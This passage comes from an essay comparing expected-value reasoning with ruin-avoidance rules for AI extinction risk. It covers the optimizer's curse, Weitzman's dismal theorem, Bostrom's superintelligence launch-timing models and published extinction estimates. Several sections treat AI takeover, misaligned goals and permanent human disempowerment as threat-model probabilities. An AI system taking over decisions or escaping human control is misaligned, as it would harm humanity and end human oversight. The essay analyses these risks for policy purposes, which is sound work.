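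Another of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. It put the risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument doesn't mean the project is dangerous.

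Allowing for flawed arguments doesn't forbid every action. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Better evidence can also lower the estimated risk. If a second, independent argument is as reliable as the AI model and reaches the same figure, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls from 101 in a million to about 2 in a million. A strict ruin rule would refuse the project at either figure, but the correction can support going ahead, because it is a way of calculating expected value properly.

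### Why the safest-looking projects are riskier than they look

Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out when people choose between options, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with options that are all worth zero and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates will average 0.85, and the highest of 30 about 2.

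The same thing happens when people choose the option with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose a regulator compares ten AI designs that each carry a 1% risk of extinction. Each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so the estimates are right on average. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one design gets the lower figure, in which case the regulator will pick a design that looks ten times safer than it is.

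Suppose regulators approve 100 projects this way in the same year. As in the earlier examples, each project brings an immediate benefit of 5v, where v is the value of a year of humanity's existence, and the whole future is worth 1,000v.

| | As estimated | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk per project | 0.1% | 1% |
| Extinction risk from all 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| Expected loss | 95v | 634v |
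| Total benefit | 500v | 500v |
| Net value | +405v | −134v |

Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior, a judgment about the likely values made before seeing the estimates, and moving each estimate towards it. Noisier estimates should move further. If regulators know that designs of this kind usually carry a risk of about 1%, they should attribute an estimate of 0.1% mainly to an error that made the risk look too low.

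This can reverse a choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of one box accurately labelled as holding 50 gold coins and nine boxes with unreliable labels, the highest of which was 60. All nine held 45 coins, so someone who trusted the highest label would have got five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box held.

Other readers asked where the prior should come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar paper by Gelman both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use a group of related cases to estimate how far to adjust each one. This works well for investments or medical treatments, where people eventually see many results. It is much harder for extinction, because there is no record of past projects that ended in it.

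### The dismal theorem

Uncertainty about a probability distribution can also dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2009) proved a version of this, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

If the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, disastrous falls in consumption are extremely unlikely. But people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data. Allowing for this replaces the normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution, whose fatter tails make extreme results more likely. The chance of a result ten standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 10^23 under the normal distribution, but roughly 1 in 1.3 million under a t-distribution based on about ten observations.

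The other half of the theorem concerns how badly people need consumption after a disaster. With a constant risk-aversion coefficient γ, an extra unit of consumption is worth

c^(−γ) = e^(−γy)

As y falls, this value rises exponentially, while the probability in the t-distribution falls only as a power of y. The rise in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

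Weitzman didn't think society should pay an infinite price, so he set a floor under consumption, based on how much people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilization. If γ is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when the value of civilization is 100 times annual consumption per person, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. The floor makes the price finite, but the price grows without limit as the value of civilization rises, and nobody has a good estimate of that value.

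Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs both very fat tails and a utility function that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also pointed out that the theorem contains no policy choice, so an infinite expected loss doesn't by itself show what to do.

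Later work supports part of this criticism. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) accepted the objection about the utility function but found those about fat tails unconvincing. The paper also shows that the infinite result can return in a policy choice if spending changes only the odds of catastrophe. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked estimates of climate damage from three economic models. Two didn't support the theorem, and the third supported it mainly at low discount rates, though a meta-analysis of published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

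The objection about utility is decisive for human extinction if the value of the future is finite. Consumption can't keep falling after everyone is dead, and in the example above the loss can't exceed 1,000v, however fat the tail is. Weitzman's warning about data still applies, because we can learn very little about the probability of the worst years from observing ordinary ones. That is a reason to distrust a very low estimate, but the correction for flawed arguments already allows for it.

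### What is left for rules

A careful Bayesian can account for all these problems in an expected value calculation by including the chance that the model is wrong, adjusting for selection and using a distribution with fatter tails. An analyst who did this honestly and competently would not need a ruin rule, so the case for such rules depends on who makes the estimates and what happens when they are wrong.

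People who estimate a project's risks often benefit if it goes ahead. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) examines how the physics laboratory CERN assessed fears that its Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. All five members of its safety group worked in CERN's theory division. The reasons for confidence also kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, but dropped that argument after a prominent physicist questioned the theory. A 2008 analysis relied partly on the survival of certain stars.

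Johnson doesn't conclude that the collider was dangerous, but this history shows how a demand for numbers can lead people to misstate or avoid them. CERN's chief scientific officer said that officials had instructions to call the probability zero instead of very small. At a talk by a CERN theorist, an audience member praised the speaker for avoiding the word "probability", since any number above zero, multiplied by the loss of the planet, could make the experiment look like a bad choice.

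For the *Challenger* space shuttle, the optimistic estimate was disastrously wrong. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned against launching in freezing weather, but their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board.

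NASA could at least learn from that accident. Likewise, if officials expect ten road deaths from a new car and see 100, they can correct their estimates. But if one of the 100 AI projects above kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the estimate. There is a 37% chance that humanity survives all of them, and the officials will then have a perfect record that seems to confirm their figure of 0.1%.

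These problems can justify a rule that an ideal analyst would not need. Suppose every project has a benefit of 5v and an estimated risk of 0.1%, but some unknown share of the estimates are ten times too low. If that share is 20%, the average risk is 0.28%, and approving all the projects is still worthwhile. If it is 50%, the average risk is 0.55%, and refusing them all is better. The break-even share is about 44%. The case for the rule therefore still depends on expected value, but officials can decide once for a whole class of projects, before any developer can argue for an exception.

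The rule also has to be hard to manipulate. A 0.01% limit on estimated risk offers little protection if developers supply the estimates, since they can adjust the assumptions until the estimate is 0.009%. Johnson suggests that judges consider things they can check without doing the physics, such as whether the assessors have careers at stake and how many debatable steps their argument takes. Rules about who assesses a project, what evidence they need and who can stop it can similarly be enforced without recalculating the risk.

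A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* argued more broadly for this approach, saying that good forecasters weigh many rough considerations instead of correcting one long calculation. That is plausible when the calculation depends on a prior nobody can check. The argument supports independent reviews and wide safety margins much better than it supports an absolute ban, because a ban also ignores most of those considerations.

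### When nobody can settle on one probability

The Bayesian reply assumes that people can average over their uncertainty to get a single probability. The economist Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in 1961 with two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences, since red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance.

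Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, allows this preference. The decision-maker uses a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected utility under each of them, and picks the option with the highest minimum. If the second urn could contain anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, the lowest chance of winning is 30% for either colour, so the decision-maker picks the first urn.

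Building the earlier AI system, with a benefit of 25v and an average extinction risk of 2%, had a higher expected value than never building it. But an official who used maxmin and knew only that the risk was between 0% and 4% would reject the system, because its value at 4% risk is 25v − 40v = −15v.

This departs from expected utility, and it makes people more cautious when they know less. But it doesn't always favour refusing to build AI. If the same system would also remove a separate extinction risk of between 0% and 6%, the worst result of refusing is −60v, and the official should build it. The answer also depends heavily on which probabilities are in the set. The official should build the original system if the upper limit is 2% and refuse if it is 3%. If the set runs from 0% to 100% for every option, all the options have the same worst case and the theory can't rank them. Under this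 theory, developers and their critics would argue about the ends of the range instead of the average, and both would have the same reasons to skew their figures.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A small probability of a huge benefit can also be a reason to take a risk. In a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magic powers to create a vast number of happy lives in return. The listener is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if the listener's doubt grows more slowly than the number of lives promised, the stranger can always name a number so large that paying has the higher expected value.

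Correcting for flawed arguments makes this problem worse, because it also raises tiny probabilities of good outcomes. Suppose an analyst finds a one in a billion chance that an AI project will make the future a million times more valuable. The expected gain is 0.1% of the future's present value. If the analyst allows for a mistake in the argument and raises the chance to one in a million, the expected gain equals all of that value, enough to offset certain extinction. An analyst who makes this correction for dangers but not for benefits will look prudent but has assumed the answer.

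Ignoring all probabilities below one in a million would rule out the mugger's promise, but it would also rule out small risks of ruin. If 10,000 AI systems each carried a risk of extinction just under that limit, the total risk would be about 1%. It is better to demand more evidence as a promise gets larger, since people can easily invent enormous numbers. This gives a reason to doubt the mugger without dismissing every small risk. By Price's rough count, about one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident, and airlines take that risk seriously because they have good evidence that accidents happen.

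### Is the risk from AI a small probability?

Price suggests the airline figure as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Several published estimates are about a million times higher. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Maxwell (2026) added in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered current risks low. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which isn't the same as extinction.

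Other forecasts are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with figures from a group of experts:

| Source of estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Rough yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Amodei, as the institute describes it | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% | 1%, if the period is 30 years |
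| Experts | AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.3% | Just under 0.1% |
| Experts | AI-related catastrophe | By 2050 | 2% | Just under 0.1% |

The experts' yearly figure is less than a tenth of Hubinger's, even though a catastrophe doesn't have to kill everybody. The Forecasting Research Institute has also launched a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, and says the best models are nearly as accurate as top human forecasters. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers are already known, so they can't measure it for forecasts of extinction.

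Critics doubt that any of these numbers should guide policy. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such probabilities have no data behind them and make a wild claim seem authoritative. Shendruk also restates Hubinger's "next decade" as "by 2030", which would more than double the implied yearly risk. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public will take 10% as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction caused by AI.

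Critics are right that Hubinger's 10% isn't a measurement. Reporters are also more likely to cover the most alarming estimate, and the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high, a selection effect like the optimizer's curse. But rejecting the number doesn't show that the risk is small. In the example with a benefit of 5v and 1,000v at stake, the highest acceptable risk is 0.5%. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that Hubinger's figure is right, and no risk otherwise, already puts the risk at 0.5%. To approve the project, a critic needs positive reasons to think the risk is lower, beyond the fact that nobody knows what it is.

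People can also reach a view on policy without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

If the risk is anywhere near 10%, the argument for caution doesn't depend on special reasoning about small probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that their correction hardly matters for a risk of that size, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. Even the experts' estimate of 2% by 2050 is 20,000 times larger than one in a million. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, even if future generations count for nothing. The dispute is then about whether the estimate is roughly right and how much a given policy would reduce the risk.

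The small-probability defence applies better to claims about individual AI systems. A developer might accept that AI in general is dangerous but use a safety argument to estimate the risk from its own system at one in a million. Allowing for a flaw in that argument, as in the first example, raises the estimate to about 1 in 10,000. If 100 systems rely on the same argument and each adds a separate risk, the total risk is about 0.6%, almost all of it from the chance that the shared argument is flawed.

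## When do the two ways of reasoning recommend different AI policies?

Suppose three officials have to decide when to launch a superintelligent AI, and they agree about all the probabilities. Launching it now carries a 10% risk of extinction. Ten more years of safety research would lower that to 8%, but each year before the launch there is a 0.1% risk that something else ends humanity. A successful launch removes these other risks.

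One official wants to make extinction as unlikely as possible. Another maximises expected value on the total view, which counts everyone who might ever live. A third maximises expected value on a person-affecting view, which in this example counts only people alive today.

### Launch now or wait ten years

If the officials launch now, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. If they wait, it has to survive ten years of other risks and then the launch:

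0.999^10 × 0.92 = 0.911

The official who minimises extinction therefore waits, because waiting lowers the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. The total-view official also waits if the future is long enough. Suppose the good years after a launch end at a fixed date, so that a ten-year delay uses up ten of them, and the years spent waiting are worth nothing in comparison. Waiting is still better if there are more than about 840 good years to come. Bostrom uses this reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* to justify long delays.

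The person-affecting official also has to count the people who will die of ordinary causes during the delay. About 0.75% of living people die each year, so the chance that a typical person alive today is still alive after a launch in ten years is

0.9925^10 × 0.911 = 0.845

| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 90% | 91.1% |
| Chance that a person alive today survives to benefit | 90% | 84.5% |

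If AI would greatly lengthen people's lives, this official launches now. Waiting gives people ten more ordinary years, which matter more if AI would add fewer years to their lives. The two options are equally good if a successful launch gives each survivor about 174 more years.

The officials disagree because they count different lives, and changing their decision rules would not change their answers. If the person-affecting official minimised a typical living person's chance of missing the benefits instead of maximising expected value, launching now would still be better, with a 10% chance against 15.5% for delaying. The other two officials already use different rules and agree with each other.

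### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the person-affecting case for launching fairly soon. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient could die on the operating table or live for many more years, but will probably die within months if they refuse the operation. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison for AI than Russian roulette, in which refusing to play is safe.

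In the simplest model, the choice is between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect around 1,400. Launching with an extinction risk of x therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

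Few people think that now and never are the only options, so Bostrom also models when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r, people die at a rate m₀ before the launch, and they die at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Until then, another year of research saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. The formula gives these delays:

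| Extinction risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are for high risks that fall at a slow or moderate rate. Waiting is rarely worthwhile if the risk falls very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it falls very fast.

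Other assumptions change these results somewhat. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay is zero again. Bostrom also includes some risk aversion, using a coefficient of 0.26 from research on how people value extra years of life. Someone with that coefficient would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, but would accept a 40% risk of death for the same gain. In the choice between now and never, this risk aversion lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. Bostrom's curve is much gentler than the bounded ones Jones used for consumption, so the finding that risk aversion makes little difference depends on the choice of curve.

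A more detailed model separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, from the time between its invention and its full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the invention, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The best policy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

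Testing makes a pause more useful. In this version, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk starts at 50%, and passing one test lowers it to about 20%, even if the system hasn't improved. The best policy is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, so the pause has the option value described earlier.

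### How many people die while waiting?

The timing model makes waiting look worse than it is by assuming that one in 40 living people dies each year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it is more than three times the real annual death rate. Most deaths among people alive today are decades away. The only lives lost to a short delay are those of people who die during it, so the loss depends on the near-term death rate.

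With a death rate of 0.75% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the risk at which it is best to launch drops from 18.6% to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. That delay is about nine years if the death rate has risen to 1% by then as today's population ages. A person-affecting view can therefore support a fairly long pause, even if AI would let people live for 1,400 years.

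### What the critics say

Bostrom says the paper doesn't support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and stranger possibilities, such as infinite value and the moral status of digital minds. It also lists many ways a pause could fail. Work might move to more secretive or less careful developers, or faster chips might accumulate and make later progress more sudden. A pause meant to be short could become permanent.

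In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this disclaimer a deniability clause. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which Bostrom can advance the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that a certain moral view implies it. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complex view.

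Häggström also objects that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people alive today care about what happens after they die, and he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. A person-affecting view needn't be selfish. If existing people want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates that wish as well as shortening their lives.

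Even a modest concern for later generations makes the recommended wait much longer. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, still using Bostrom's high death rate, someone willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of people not yet born would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. They would then launch at a risk of 6.4% instead of 18.6%.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody builds superintelligence. Consent is a separate issue from the choice between expected value and ruin rules, since an official could follow either without asking anyone. Requiring consent could also count against a long delay if a majority preferred to take the risk.

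Other critics object to the measure itself. Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of people who die, so under the simplest model it would also be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain to give 1,400 years each to the other 3%. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Some critics also think ordinary medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would justify longer delays. If ageing slowed by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would harm people about as much as a wait of less than ten years does now.

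The advice to pause only at the end also has a practical problem. Clark, in *Import AI 445*, says critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, because grabbing too early or too late is disastrous. Bostrom's models assume that somebody knows when AGI has arrived and can then stop. Developers who have just raced to build it may be unable or unwilling to stop.

### Whose ruin?

In Bostrom's comparison, ruin is the patient's death. Each person could die of ordinary causes before the launch or die because of it, and both are absorbing states. No choice rules out both, so nobody can follow a strict rule against ruin. The choice that minimises the total chance of death differs from person to person.

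In the example where launching now carries a 10% risk and launching in ten years carries an 8% risk, launching now is safer for anyone with more than about a 2.2% chance of dying of ordinary causes within ten years. That includes most older and sick people. Waiting is slightly safer for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, who has less than a 1% chance of dying in that time. For someone with an even chance of living another ten years, waiting would cut the chance of benefiting from the launch from 90% to 46%.

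Humanity differs from the patient because new people are born as others die. If everyone now alive had children and then died over the next century, that would be normal, but if they died without having children, humanity would be extinct. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that people may reasonably accept a higher risk for themselves than for humanity, since reproduction protects a population against individual deaths but nothing protects it against extinction. There is an evolutionary argument for this difference, although what evolution favours doesn't settle what people ought to want.

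They also warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision for everyone, and may be unusually willing to take risks. Bostrom's distinction between people with much to gain and people with much to lose also matters here, because a leader who is old or ambitious may have a personal interest in launching much earlier than most of the population would want.

### What Growiec and Prettner find

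Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a government should accept for faster economic growth. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and assign probabilities to four events: such AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and, if its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

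p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50%, the total is about 19%. The second term allows for a delayed catastrophe. For example, an AI could serve people well for decades while the side effects of rapid growth slowly made the planet uninhabitable.

In their model, humans who keep control are too slow for an explosion of growth, so the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover. With a takeover, it might grow by 30%. At a discount rate of 3%, these are the limits on what the government should accept:

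| Risk-aversion coefficient | Highest risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, which puts a ceiling on utility. With that coefficient, the government in their model should practically never accept a risk that keeps rising as people consume more.

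The limits are very low partly because extinction is assigned such a low utility. The results imply that extinction has the same utility as living on about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, which is one dollar a year for somebody who now spends $47,000. With a coefficient of 1.5, today's utility is then within half a percent of the ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. If extinction were instead as bad as living on a hundredth of today's consumption, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 6%. Jones's cutoffs were sensitive to the same assumption.

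Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society should pay to remove the danger completely. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, it should permanently give up 87.5% of its consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. To prevent certain extinction in 100 years, it should give up 92%. Even if p₃ and p₄ are 1% each, it should give up at least 10%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

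These payments are less extreme than they sound, because consumption in the model grows by 30% a year. Giving up 87.5% of it undoes about seven years of growth. The figures also assume the payment removes the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do. Jones's estimate of 15.8% of GDP is a better guide to how much to spend now, since it allows for slower growth and for safety work that only partly succeeds. Both results support spending much more than governments do now, and both use expected utility.

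### A very large permanent benefit

The two ways of reasoning conflict most clearly when an AI would improve the future but leave other extinction risks unchanged. Suppose such an AI would make every future year ten times as good but carries a 10% risk of extinction, and the only alternative is never to build it. On the total view, building it has nine times the expected value of not building it. An official who minimises the risk of extinction would refuse, because the AI can only add to that risk.

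A larger benefit matters much less if people can wait for the AI to become safer. In Bostrom's model, with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinite benefit justifies an immediate launch only if the risk is below about 34%. Above that, waiting raises the chance of getting the benefit by enough to outweigh the delay.

On the total view, ordinary deaths don't end the future, so only extinction risks count against waiting. If those are 0.1% a year and there is no discounting, the same formula gives a limit of 0.94%. An official who minimises extinction would launch at exactly the same limit if a successful launch removed the other risks. If the AI risk started at 20%, both would wait about 29 years. So when the benefit is enormous, they disagree about whether to build a dangerous AI at all, but hardly about when.

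### Risks from waiting

In the original example, waiting makes extinction less likely only if the yearly risk from other causes is below about 0.22%. If engineered pandemics raised that risk to 0.3%, humanity's chance of surviving a ten-year wait would be 89.3%, and all three officials would launch now. Expected value gives a death from a pandemic the same weight as a death from AI, but a strict ruin rule that forbids people to create a risk of extinction would still require the officials to wait, even though waiting would be more dangerous.

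A pause might also become permanent. On the total view, if AI would make the future vastly better, a 1.2% chance of a permanent ban is enough to cancel the gain from waiting. An official who minimises the risk of extinction needs to choose a period over which to measure that risk before judging such a ban. With a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes, never launching carries a 5% risk of extinction over 50 years and an 18% risk over 200, compared with 10% for launching now. The ban is the more dangerous choice if the period is longer than about 105 years.

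### Discounting the future

At a 3% discount rate, a year 196 years from now counts 0.28% as much as a year today, so Growiec and Prettner find that certain extinction in 196 years is as acceptable as a 0.28% risk of extinction now. Someone trying to prevent extinction would reject the first but might accept the second.

Discounting also affects when to launch. At a 3% discount rate, the total-view official in the original example should launch now if success would make life at least 15% better, because the benefits lose about a quarter of their value in ten years. But the total view counts all lives equally, so it gives no reason to discount people merely because they live later. It does justify discounting for the chance that they never exist, but the 0.1% yearly risk already accounts for that.

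### Outcomes worse than extinction

Developers could reduce the risk of extinction in a way that makes permanent misery more likely. Suppose a rushed method of controlling an AI lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%, but adds a 3% chance that a small group uses the AI to rule everyone else cruelly forever. If a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent cruel rule −1, expected value falls from 0.90 to 0.89 − 0.03, or 0.86. An official who minimises the risk of extinction would adopt the method, but one who maximises expected value would reject it.

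Some of Bostrom's critics object that his surgery comparison leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent misery, because the worst thing that can happen to the patient is death. A ruin rule could count permanent misery as ruin, but it would also need a measure of how much worse misery is than extinction. Without one, it would treat a 3% risk of either as equally serious.

### Small risks, many times

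Suppose a company releases four AI systems a year, each with a 0.01% risk of extinction. If the future is again worth 1,000v, each release has an expected loss of about 0.1v. If each release also brings a benefit of 0.2v, expected value favours the releases, even though 25 years of them carry a total extinction risk of about 1%. An official who minimises the risk of extinction would refuse them all.

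If each release brings only 0.05v, expected value rejects it too. A limit of 0.1% on the risk from any single release, which regulators might well adopt, would be more permissive. It would approve all 100 of these systems whether or not their benefits justified the risk. A ruin rule that sets a limit for each project can therefore be less cautious than expected value, and limiting the total risk would only partly correct this.

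### When they agree

All three officials wait if waiting makes the launch much safer. If ten years of research would cut the risk from 50% to 25%, waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 74% and a typical living person's chance of benefiting to 69%.

Some real proposals involve delays of about this length. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* states a focus on minimising existential risk, which is close to the aim of the official who minimises extinction. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 with a 10% risk. That official should support the delay if it brings the risk below about 9.1%. The person-affecting official, with very long lives at stake, should support it only if the risk falls to about 2%.

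Short delays cause much less disagreement. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment. The company also wanted time to improve the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained AI.

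A delay at one company may set AI as a whole back by much less than six weeks, since its rivals keep working. Suppose it postpones both the dangers and the benefits by two and a half days. Roughly 425,000 people, about 0.005% of the world's population, would die of ordinary causes in that time. A person-affecting official should approve the delay if the extra safety work cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.005 percentage points. An official who minimises extinction would need a cut of about 0.0007 points to offset two and a half more days of other risks. Even if the benefits came six weeks later, the person-affecting official would need a cut of only about 0.09 points.

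Nobody has measured how much the delay reduces the risk, but these thresholds are low enough that the officials would probably agree. Their main worry would also be the same, that a less careful rival could get ahead during the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay raised the risk of extinction in this way, all three officials would oppose it.
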